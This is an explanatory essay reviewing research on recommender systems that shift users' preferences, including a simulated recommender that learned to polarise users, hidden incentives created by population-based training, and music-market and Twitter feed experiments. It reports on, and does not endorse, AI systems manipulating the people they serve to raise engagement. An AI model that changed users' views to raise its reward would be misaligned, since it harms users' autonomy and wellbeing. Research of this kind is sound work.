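| 10 | 5.0 | 8.4 |

A system that counts only one round picks A, and a system that counts two or more picks B.

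Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of actions. It usually weighs the future with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a click in the next round is worth γ, a click in the round after that γ², and so on. If B has to appear *k* times before the user changes, always showing B beats always showing A when

0.3 + 0.6 × γᵏ > 0.5

which means γᵏ > 1/3. With γ at 0.9, B is worth showing even if the change takes ten rounds. With γ at 0.4, B has to work the first time. Both values come from real research: Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, cite a news recommender that used 0.4 and a product recommender that used 0.9.

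Most commercial systems are closer to the one-round optimiser. X's formula adds up the reactions that a post is likely to get now, and *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a common industry practice of predicting brief engagement and showing whatever scores highest. Such a system would pick A. Russell's argument therefore applies only to a system that is rewarded in some way for later rounds.

The click counts also don't show how the user changed. B could be a political channel that hardened her views, or the first episode of a serial that made her want to watch the second. Russell had the first kind of change in mind, but both produce a 0.3 followed by a run of 0.9s.

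A system that counts only one round of clicks can also change people. Suppose item C is clickbait that gets 0.6 clicks now but disappoints the user, who then clicks on any later item at a rate of only 0.2. The one-round optimiser picks C over A. Over ten rounds, C leads to 2.4 clicks and A to 5.0, so a system that looks further ahead avoids C. Carroll, Foote and colleagues use a similar case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) and note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

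Lengthening the horizon removes some reasons to change users, but they also proved that it can add others. Suppose a user has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return from the second to the first. If the changed user yields a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged user ever could, some horizon is long enough to make changing the user the best policy. In the example, these averages are 0.9 and 0.5, and two rounds are enough.

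### How a short-sighted system can be rewarded for later clicks

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a system can come to favour items like B even if every learner in it optimises only for the present round. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. A recommender can cause it by changing what its users like or who its users are.

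In their terms, an incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if not. It is *pursued* if the learner does act on it. These terms roughly match the three parts of Russell's claim.

An outer training loop can reveal the incentive. This second process compares learners and selects which to keep. Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then randomly adjusts every learner's settings. Suppose one learner happens to show B a few times early on. When the outer loop compares scores, its user is clicking at a rate of 0.9 and the other users at 0.5, so the loop copies that learner, even though no learner calculated that changing its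 user would raise its score.

The researchers built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests, to detect this. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best forecast for each. But a forecast above 0.5 for the second number makes the first number exactly zero in the next round. Such a forecast adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes the first number's variance from the next round.

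The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the learner's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. Always cooperating earns 0 points per round, compared with −½ for always defecting, but a learner that counts only the current round should defect. Cooperation corresponds to item B, so a learner passes the test by defecting.

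Ordinary learners passed both tests. With population-based training they often failed, especially when the population was large and the outer loop ran often. One ordinary method, Q-learning, also failed the game in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It had no outer loop, and the researchers had set its discount factor to zero. Q-learning estimates the average reward that follows each action. If the previous moves were evenly mixed, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But the learner mostly repeats its last move, so its data mostly come from cooperating after it has cooperated, which earns 0, and defecting after it has defected, which earns −½. The two estimates end up close together, and the learner can get stuck cooperating. A setting meant to make a recommender short-sighted may therefore fail to do so.

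Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner works to change its user, the next learner gets the benefit, so the first gains no advantage when the learners are compared. In the unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour, cooperation, to nearly the level of the ordinary learners, although it still reached 20 per cent in one setup with ten learners.

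It didn't work well in their third environment, a toy news service where showing an article always raised the user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but the user base and the users' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The extra change appeared only in learners with accuracy above 60 per cent. Below that level, population-based training was associated with less change than ordinary training.

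The researchers built the drift into this environment, so the experiment tests only whether the outer loop adds to it. The outer loop selected for accuracy, and after a few hundred steps the service typically had only one type of user left. A recommender becomes more accurate by driving away the people it can't predict, but a company paid for total viewing would notice the loss.

Companies run a version of the outer loop by hand. When engineers test two ranking systems on separate groups of users for two months and keep the one with more engagement, they are selecting on the state of the users at the end. Context swapping would be awkward here because moving users between the systems would spoil the measurement of long-term effects.

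### A recommender that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a system that does take later rounds into account. They use "user tampering" to mean that a recommender manipulates a user's opinions as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement. In their terms, tampering is *learnable* if the system can affect the user's preferences and would gain from doing so. The system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences.

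Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender showed a user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing posts from the opposing side raised partisan users' chance of clicking on posts from their own side, up to 0.75. They based this rule on research suggesting that people who see a lot of opposing content can become more polarised.

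For left-wing users, the system used roughly the first quarter of the session to infer their politics. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on. By the second half they were more left-wing, and it mainly showed them left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users and simply catered to the centrist. This strategy can increase total clicks. Suppose seven opposing posts were enough to bring the strong-left user to 0.75. The system would lose 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 clicks on those posts and gain 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 in the second half.

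The gain from polarising users seems to have been small. A crude rule, which recommended ten posts at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced the manipulative policy when a harmless one was almost as good. A sceptic could reply that if polarising people barely beats a crude rule in a simulation designed to allow it, the reward for doing so on a real platform may be too small to find.

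Their definition of exploitation is useful because it provides a test, but the test doesn't always match whether a system is harmful. A system that introduces people to jazz because jazz fans listen more would count as exploitative. A system that shows extreme videos only because they get immediate clicks would not, since the same training would lead it to recommend those videos even if nobody's views ever changed.

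### Predicting a shift before it happens

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies forecast how a new recommender would change its users before they deploy it. The researchers train a neural network on logs of what users saw and chose. The network estimates a user's current preferences from her history, and a fixed rule uses those preferences to predict her choice from the next list of items. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match the real choices. To forecast a new recommender's effect, the researchers have it choose a list, use the network to simulate the user's response, and repeat.

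They then compare the forecast with two "safe shifts", changes that they trust not to be especially harmful. These are no change at all and the way preferences would change under a random recommender, which stands in for having no recommender. The training penalty favors choices that would also have appealed to the user as she was at the start, and to the user she would have become with the random feed.

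The test used simulated users who chose more consistently under some preferences than others, so a system could gain by shifting users toward those preferences. The table shows total engagement value per user, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | The user's preferences at the time | Her initial preferences | Her preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
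| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system had the most engaged users, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by those users' earlier preferences. The short-sighted system pushed users in the same direction, less strongly. The penalty reduces the long-horizon system's engagement by 30 per cent, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. That puts it below even the ordinary short-sighted system, so a company whose revenue depends on engagement would have a reason to leave the penalty out.

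Those scores assume exact knowledge of how users change. Scores from the learned model ranked the penalised and unpenalised long-horizon systems correctly but overrated the unpenalised one, putting its value by initial preferences at 1.28 when the true value was −0.08.

With real users, there would be no known preferences to check the estimates against. The method also depends on an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices, and it needs logs from a varied set of past recommenders. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences change in more complicated ways, and that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users. Their random baseline isn't neutral, as the simulation by Jiang and colleagues showed.

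### Whose preferences should count

Predicting exactly how a recommender will change a user's preferences wouldn't settle whether the change is good. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one anyway, he rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every later one +100. By the third showing, the total is positive. A system that maximizes the total of the ratings Bob gives at each showing will therefore convert him, and he will approve of this afterward.

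The paper compares eight objectives that a designer might choose instead, and finds a flaw in each.

| Preferences that count | Flaw |
|---|---|
| Those the user has at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| Those the user has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Those the user had at the start | Can lock the user in, or make the later self miserable |
| Those the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the user do better than that, and can still reward unwanted influence |
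| Those of each moment, if the system leaves their course unchanged | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Those of the present moment, with no thought for the next | Still allows clickbait, and performs worse |
| One set that the designer judges correct | Somebody has to make that judgment |
| All reachable sets, none of which may rate the result below inaction | May permit only doing nothing |

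The third row is less obvious than the others. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one even after he comes to hate it.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that there is no definitive answer to which of a person's changing preferences should count, though they note that people manage to help each other acceptably without one. This is awkward for the view that recommenders reflect what people want, because if a feed has changed someone, whether it now gives her what she wants depends on whether we go by her preferences before or after the change.

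### Evidence from systems in use

In April 2021 the blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* quoted Russell's passage. The writer was sure that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described, but doubted that existing ones did. Making people more predictable is hard, the writer argued, so any gain from it would probably be lost among random noise and the larger gains from showing people what they will click on today. Readers replied with anecdotes about television news and with a Facebook experiment that used reinforcement learning to adjust notifications, but neither measured a change in preferences. A year later Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, wrote that the degree of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

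Experience at the audio service Spotify supports the point about noise. Maystre and colleagues report that even large, lasting changes to recommendations often have effects that big experiments can't distinguish from ordinary variation in behaviour. They compare measuring one recommendation's effect on months of listening to measuring one unhealthy meal's effect on lifetime health. In their offline tests, a general-purpose learner needed up to 120,000 times as much data as a method with built-in assumptions about listening habits.

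With those assumptions, though, Spotify did build a long-horizon recommender for podcasts, and by July 2024 it was serving hundreds of millions of listeners. It values a recommendation roughly as

(increase in the chance of a listen today) × (1 + extra days of future listening that a listen brings)

Suppose recommending a comedy show raises the chance of a listen by 0.05, and a listen leads to two more days of listening to the show. Counting the first day, the recommendation's value is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. A daily news podcast with an increase of only 0.03 but nine more days scores 0.03 × 10 = 0.30, so it ranks higher. In one test, this method raised the listening time that came from recommendations by 81 per cent over 60 days for the affected users.

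So at least one large company has rewarded its recommender for altering what people do months later. Russell's claim is stronger than this. A listener may form a new habit only because she has found a show that suited her all along. The model also credits a recommendation only with future listening to the same show, so it can't learn a plan like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where one kind of post raised the value of another.

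A newer field experiment shows why lasting change is weak evidence of such a plan. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studied a temporary campaign to promote a social good on a platform. Users responded to the campaign, the recommender learned from their responses and altered their feeds, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. The paper suggests that such campaigns can uncover latent preferences, which would fit the view that recommenders reflect what people want. Even so, learning from recent behaviour, as any recommender does, was enough for a short campaign to have a lasting effect.

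Better evidence would come from training a short-sighted and a long-horizon version of a recommender on the same data and randomly assigning users to them. If Russell is right, the long-horizon version should show some users items they seldom click on, more often than is necessary to learn their tastes, and stop once those users have changed. Researchers would then have to give both groups the same feed for some weeks and see whether their choices and stated preferences still differed, since any earlier difference might only reflect what each version was showing. Spotify's experiments randomly assigned users to short-sighted and long-horizon versions, but the published results cover listening rather than taste.

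## Experiments that run the same market several times

If popularity reflects taste, the same songs should become hits again when a music market starts over. Nobody can restart a real market to check, so several research teams have built small online markets and run each one many times with real people.

### Music Lab

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors to a website called Music Lab. Most of the visitors came from a site popular with American teenagers. They chose which songs to play, rated each one from one to five stars while it played, and could then download it for free.

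The software assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. It split the rest evenly among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and visitors to one world could not see the counts in another.

The researchers ran two versions of the experiment. In experiment 1, which ran from October to December 2004, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor. In experiment 2, which ran until March 2005, each world listed its songs in one column with the most downloaded at the top, which amounts to a very simple ranking algorithm with no personalisation. The independent visitors also saw the songs in one column, but in random order.

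Salganik and colleagues defined a song's quality as its share of downloads in the independent condition. This share measures what this population chose without knowing what others had chosen, not artistic merit. The reflection view requires a measure of this kind.

They measured inequality between songs with the Gini coefficient. They measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its market share between every pair of worlds. If a song had 10 per cent of downloads in one world, 4 per cent in another and 1 per cent in a third, the differences would be 6, 9 and 3 points, and its unpredictability would be 6 points. The unpredictability of the whole market is the average over all 48 songs.

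Two groups of 700 people will differ somewhat by chance even if nobody copies anyone. To allow for this, the researchers randomly split the independent visitors into two halves, each about the size of a world, and measured the same differences between them. They repeated this 1,000 times.

In both experiments, songs' popularity was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent condition, and the worlds differed from each other by more than the random halves did. Both effects were larger in experiment 2. Taste still limited the results, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The songs in the middle varied most in rank.

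The increase between the experiments is harder to interpret than the effects within each one. The researchers recruited from different parts of the teenage site, and the share of women and girls rose from 36 to 74 per cent. In experiment 2, they also changed how visible the counts were and which songs came first. A visitor who ignored the counts but started at the top of the column would still have favoured the early leaders. Experiment 2 is therefore weaker evidence that people copy each other, but more relevant to feeds, which also determine what people see first.

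The markets were also small. At least half the visitors downloaded nothing, and a world in experiment 2 had about 1,000 downloads, or roughly 21 per song. The random halves show that small numbers alone don't explain the differences between worlds, but not whether those differences would have lasted in a bigger market.

### Turning the chart upside down

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, used a music market with 12,207 participants to test whether songs falsely shown as popular would become popular. In two of the market's worlds, they let real download counts build up and then inverted them. The most popular song swapped its count and position with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on. The researchers then added later visitors' downloads to these false counts.

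For most songs, the false popularity became partly real. But the very best songs recovered, and visitors downloaded fewer songs overall. Many of them probably started at the top of the list, liked those songs less, and left. A platform that promotes the wrong items may therefore lose some engagement, but its staff would notice the loss only if they had a better ranking for comparison.

In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same data. He looked at the 20 pairs of songs in which the swap had favoured the worse one. In every pair, the better song gained ground afterwards, and in most it received more new downloads than the song promoted over it. Among the later half of visitors, the song that had been first before the swap beat the one that had been last by 99 downloads to 58 in one world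 and by 75 to 74 in the other. Van de Rijt counts both as recoveries, though the second is really a tie.

The two conclusions are compatible, because a promoted song can steadily lose the lead that the false count gave it and still do better than it would have with accurate counts.

### How quickly early luck wears off

Van de Rijt's argument rests on a simple condition. Suppose people choose between A and B, and most would pick B if they chose alone. A can keep its lead only if

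chance that the next person picks A ≥ share of earlier people who picked A

In his example, 15 per cent of people would pick A on their own, but by chance 95 per cent of the early choosers picked it. If people give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, the next people to choose pick A 55 per cent of the time. Those after them see weaker support for A and pick it less often, and eventually B takes the lead.

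If people always mix taste and popularity in fixed proportions like this, A must eventually lose unless they ignore their own taste completely, but this can take a very long time. Suppose the accident covers the first 100 choices. If taste and popularity have equal weight, B catches up after about 520 choices in total. If popularity has a weight of 0.9 and taste 0.1, B needs about 390,000. For most purposes, a song that keeps an undeserved lead for that long has won. Van de Rijt acknowledges that a temporary distortion can last long enough for someone to profit from it.

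He applied the same reasoning to the original Music Lab data. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and measured how closely the order of the songs in each half matched their order by quality. He compared this with the match that the same number of downloads by independent visitors would give.

| | Earlier half, average of eight worlds | Benchmark | Later half, average of eight worlds | Benchmark |
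|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (random order) | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Experiment 2 (most downloaded first) | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

In experiment 1, the effect of early luck on the order had almost disappeared by the later half. In experiment 2, the one that ranked its songs, a noticeable gap remained, and in one of the eight worlds the match got slightly worse, falling from 0.52 to 0.46. Van de Rijt describes the correction as nearly complete in both experiments, which seems too generous to experiment 2.

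Salganik and colleagues had reported that their measures of inequality and unpredictability stayed fairly stable as more visitors arrived. This is consistent with the table, because they measured how successful each song was, while van de Rijt measured how the songs ranked. He accepts that visible popularity can turn a slightly better song into a much bigger hit, but disputes that it can keep a worse song ahead for good.

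The early mismatch may have arisen without conformity. Van de Rijt suggests that the first visitors, faced with 48 unknown songs, tried a few and missed the best ones, and that later visitors used the counts to find better songs. Following a crowd can be sensible, and *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of choosing a busy restaurant in an unfamiliar city. So a chart that depends partly on luck may still help people more than no chart would.

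Because none of the earlier experiments had run long enough to settle the matter, van de Rijt ran a larger one with 5,068 paid online participants. They answered seven two-option questions on subjects such as wallpaper, music and imaginary election candidates. Among participants who saw no counts of other people's choices, 31 to 41 per cent chose the less popular option. For most of the others, he set false starting counts that gave this option about 93 per cent of the choices so far. The first 100 people to see these counts chose it about half the time, and for all seven questions the option that people preferred when choosing alone eventually took the lead.

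This is good evidence against permanent lock-in when people can see both options side by side. But choosing between two wallpapers is much easier than choosing among millions of videos, and the participants had nothing at stake.

### Parallel worlds of party opinion

In another experiment, political opinions didn't correct themselves. For *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) recruited equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, divided them into ten worlds, and asked them about 20 unfamiliar issues, such as banning cryptocurrencies. In eight of the worlds, participants could see which party had been more likely to agree with each statement so far, and the statement appeared in that party's colour.

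In the first experiment, with 2,271 people, the parties differed by an average of about 10 percentage points without this information and by 21 to 29 points with it. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another.

Some of those reversals mean little, because when neither party cares about an issue, chance alone will often decide which is slightly more in favour. Issues on which clear majorities took opposite sides provide stronger evidence. In one world, most Democrats endorsed a statement about student character and most Republicans opposed it, while in four other worlds the parties' positions were reversed.

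The responses of the first ten people to consider an issue in a given world predicted the later gap between the parties well, with a correlation of 0.67. The gap among people who answered independently predicted it less well. The paper gives that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

A second experiment with 2,310 people reversed that result. It used the same issues, but before giving their own opinion, participants had to pick an explanation for their party's position and predict which party would agree more, with a chance of winning $100 for correct predictions. The independent answers now predicted the outcome better (0.69) than the first ten people's answers did (0.42), so taste mattered more than early luck. Macy and colleagues think the explanation task drew attention to the statement itself and away from earlier participants' answers.

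Macy and colleagues compared the first, middle and last thirds of participants and found no sign in either experiment of the convergence that van de Rijt had found, although they don't rule it out in a longer experiment. They attribute the difference to what participants saw. Music Lab displayed counts, so each download of an unpopular song made it look a little more popular to the next visitor. The political experiment displayed only which party was ahead. Suppose 40 per cent of Democrats would agree with a statement unprompted, but 60 per cent agree when told that Democrats favour it more than Republicans do. The other 40 per cent don't change what later participants are told unless enough of them come in a row to change which party is ahead.

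They argue that this is realistic because people usually know which party backs a policy but not by how much. A ranked feed falls in between. The top post keeps its place whether it leads by one click or a million, but another post can climb one place at a time and overtake it.

It is less clear how much the participants' opinions changed. The researchers began the question with "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican" to strengthen party loyalty, and agreeing had no consequences for participants. Some may have just reported what their party seemed to think about an issue they would soon forget.

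### A single vote and a false prediction

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested how early luck affects ratings on a working news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments, giving some an early up-vote and others an early down-vote. According to MIT News, the next viewer was 32 per cent more likely to up-vote a comment that had received the false up-vote than one left alone. Comments given the false up-vote also had final scores 25 per cent higher on average.

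False down-votes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more down-votes, but also up-votes from people who seemed to be correcting them, and the two cancelled out. The researchers also checked whether a false vote drew more positive people to the comment (Taylor 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*). They found little evidence of this and concluded that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

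The up-vote effect appeared on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT or general news. An average gain of 25 per cent also doesn't show that a bad comment could overtake a good one. In an earlier field experiment that van de Rijt describes, new Kickstarter projects that received four donations from the researchers later attracted about eight times as many donations as projects that received none, but were no more likely to reach their funding goals.

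A recommender can influence people's ratings even when they don't see other people's opinions. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) studied anchoring, the tendency of people's judgments to move towards a number they have just seen. They showed people false predictions of how much they would like something, and their ratings moved towards the predictions.

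This matters for the feedback loop because the ratings become training data. Suppose a viewer would have given a film three stars, but the system predicts four and she gives it three and a half. The system records an error of half a star instead of a full star, so it looks more accurate than it is, and its next prediction for her starts from the inflated rating. Her taste may not have changed, however. She may have enjoyed the film as much as she would have anyway and been unsure how many stars to give it. Many systems now learn mainly from clicks and viewing time, and these would not inherit this particular error from her star rating.

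### When popularity controls what people see

In an appendix, Van de Rijt also reports a test closer to a recommender. Each new participant was linked to two randomly chosen earlier ones and could choose only from the options those two had picked. If both had picked A, the software automatically recorded another choice of A. With A starting at 93 per cent, this would happen about 86 per cent of the time (0.93 × 0.93), so most of the support for A came from choices in which B was unavailable.

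In this market, a small preference decides everything. Let *s* be A's current share and *c* the chance that a person offered both options picks A. The chance that the next recorded choice is A is then

*s*² + 2*s*(1 − *s*)*c*

which is greater than *s* whenever *c* is above one half. A then moves towards 100 per cent, even if people offered both options prefer it only slightly. If *c* is below one half, B eventually takes over.

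For two of the seven questions, *c* was above one half, although most people choosing independently had preferred B:

| Question | Picked A with no counts shown | Picked A with counts and both options always available | Picked A with counts and limited exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary election candidates | 39.6% | 42.6% | 53.6% |
| Environmental ideas | 31.0% | 35.5% | 55.1% |

The likely reason is that the displayed counts stayed lopsided. When everyone could see both options, choices of B soon reduced A's apparent lead, but here the automatic choices kept restoring it. The evidence is weaker than in the main experiment because only 550 people took part in this condition, and with a sample of that size, 53.6 per cent is within ordinary sampling error of one half. For the other five questions, the option that people had preferred on their own still received more than half the choices.

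A deployed recommender also controls exposure, but seldom in proportion to popularity alone. It can recommend a song to the few people likely to love it, even if the song isn't popular overall, and it can show new items to some users as a trial. Both would reduce the role of early luck. But a personalised system may rank a new song for jazz fans based on the responses of the first few jazz fans who hear it, which makes chance more important than in a chart based on everyone's responses. The experimental markets also didn't let musicians copy the early winners. The experiments show that visible popularity can make outcomes depend on early events, but the effect could be larger or smaller on Spotify or TikTok.

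A company could measure path dependence for new items without restarting its platform. It would divide its users at random into several groups, release the same songs to each, and train a separate copy of the recommender on each group's responses. It would also need groups that heard the songs in random order, to show how much the charts differ by chance. Any contact between the groups would make their charts more alike, so the test would tend to understate path dependence.

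## Comparing feeds with what users say they want

The music experiments inferred taste from what people chose when they couldn't see anyone else's choices. Researchers can also ask people what they want and compare the answers with the feeds those people get. If the two differ, a defender of the platforms can reply that people spend hours on their feeds, so they must want them. It therefore helps to understand first how someone could spend hours on a feed they don't want.

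### Staying longer on a worse feed

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a person who scrolls through a feed for longer than they want to with a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of crisps. A host who refills the bowl may be giving the guest what they want or making it harder for them to stop.

In one mathematical model, each user consists of two decision-makers. System 2 is reflective, and its preferences count as the user's real ones. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. If an item appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay.

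The outcome depends on four numbers. An item is worth *v* on average to system 2 while system 2 is still interested, and spending the same time on something else is worth *W*. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability *q*. An item appeals to system 1 with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user gains *v* − *W* per item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that, the user gets nothing from the feed and loses *W* per item, but can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Adding the phases together gives

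items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the value would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app. The table shows what happens when *v* is 2 and *W* is 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Holds system 2's interest longer | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| More moreish | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
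| More moreish still | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4 | 0 |
| Beyond that point | 1/2 | Above 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

In both the second and third rows the user views three items, but one visit is worth three times as much to them as the other. A company that sees only the length of a visit can't tell the two apart. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, visits get longer until the user suddenly quits, and the longest visits are worth nothing to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

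The company in this model only wants to make its users happy. It goes wrong because it treats users' staying as evidence that they want to stay, so better intentions wouldn't solve the problem.

The posts that are hardest to put down may also be the most worthwhile, so moreish content isn't always bad for the user. Suppose *v* rises with moreishness, so that it equals 2 + 2*p* instead of 2. As *p* increases, visits get longer, and the value of a visit to the user climbs from 2 to a peak of 3 when *p* is 1/2. Beyond that, longer visits are worth less to the user, and their value falls to zero when *p* is about 0.84, by which point the user is viewing more than seven items.

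The model shows that this could happen, but not how often it does. It also assumes that system 2 knows what a visit will be worth and decides whether to open the app, so it can't explain why someone would keep returning to an app that leaves them worse off on average. It can still explain why people regret a long evening of scrolling.

YouGov's *Most Britons have a negative view of social media companies*, a survey from June 2026, found that 46 per cent of social media users wanted to cut down, as did 67 per cent of those who spent three hours or more a day on social media. We would expect this if a lot of their time fell in the second phase, although people also say they should cut down on things they thoroughly enjoy.

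### Asking about each tweet

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) directly compares Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users between 11 and 27 February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, with the two feeds mixed in random order.

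For each tweet, users judged which emotions its author was expressing and reported which emotions they felt themselves. If the tweet was political, they also said how far left or right it was, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

Most earlier audits did not include this last question. If a ranked feed is angrier than a chronological one, its readers might prefer the angrier tweets from the people they follow and have no other way to ask for them. The ranking would then give them finer control over what they see than choosing which accounts to follow.

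The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations (SD). The SD here measures how widely scores varied among the chronological tweets.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 SD, and made readers feel worse about that side by 0.17 SD. Readers felt more of every emotion the survey covered, including happiness and anger. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier but less angry, reasoning that companies keep the algorithms that bring people back.

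The differences in what people wanted are small. Participants' answers counted as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. If the standard deviation of these scores was 0.8, which is a guess, the gain of 0.06 SD is equivalent to changing one answer from "indifferent" to "yes" in about every 20 tweets. The loss on political tweets is equivalent to changing one answer from "yes" to "indifferent" in every seven political tweets.

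Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. By users' own account, the ranked and chronological feeds were about equally good overall, but the ranked feed did worse on political tweets and seems to have done slightly better on everything else. The political result is a problem for the view that algorithms reflect what people want.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national election survey. They also had to think about every tweet, including those they would normally have scrolled past. Ratings of the tweets' emotions and hostility by the language model GPT-4 were similar to the readers' own, which makes those results more credible, but GPT-4 couldn't be used to check what people wanted. X has rebuilt its ranking since February 2023, so the figures describe a system it no longer uses.

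### Ranking by the answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on these answers by picking the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly 20 they had rated. Its tweets were happier and less angry, partisan and hostile than those in Twitter's ranked feed.

Almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Its effect on how readers felt about the two sides didn't differ significantly from that of Twitter's ranking.

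People may therefore want a feed that is more pleasant but more one-sided. However, the simulation drew on only about 20 tweets per person, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked half of them. Readers might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if the pool had included more of them.

Many tweets also tied because users had only three possible answers. The simulation broke ties at random, but when Milli and colleagues broke them in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side. A designer can therefore follow users' answers closely and still strongly influence how hostile the feed is.

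Agan and colleagues found that ranking Facebook posts by engagement showed people more posts from their own race or religion than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues, who cite this work, suggest that people may favour their own political side more deliberately than they favour their own race or religion.

### What people like and what they reply to

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with what users care about in life. The researchers studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A survey measured how much each person cared about 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tolerance, tradition, dominance and pleasure. The researchers scored posts from each person's ranked "For You" feed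 and their "Following" feed on the same 19 values.

Posts from accounts people followed tended to fit their values, but the posts the algorithm was more likely to promote tended to clash with those values. According to *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, a first-person account of the research in Fast Company Middle East, the algorithm was most likely to promote posts about tradition, obedience to rules and public safety. It was most likely to demote posts about reliability, the environment and caring for others, near or far.

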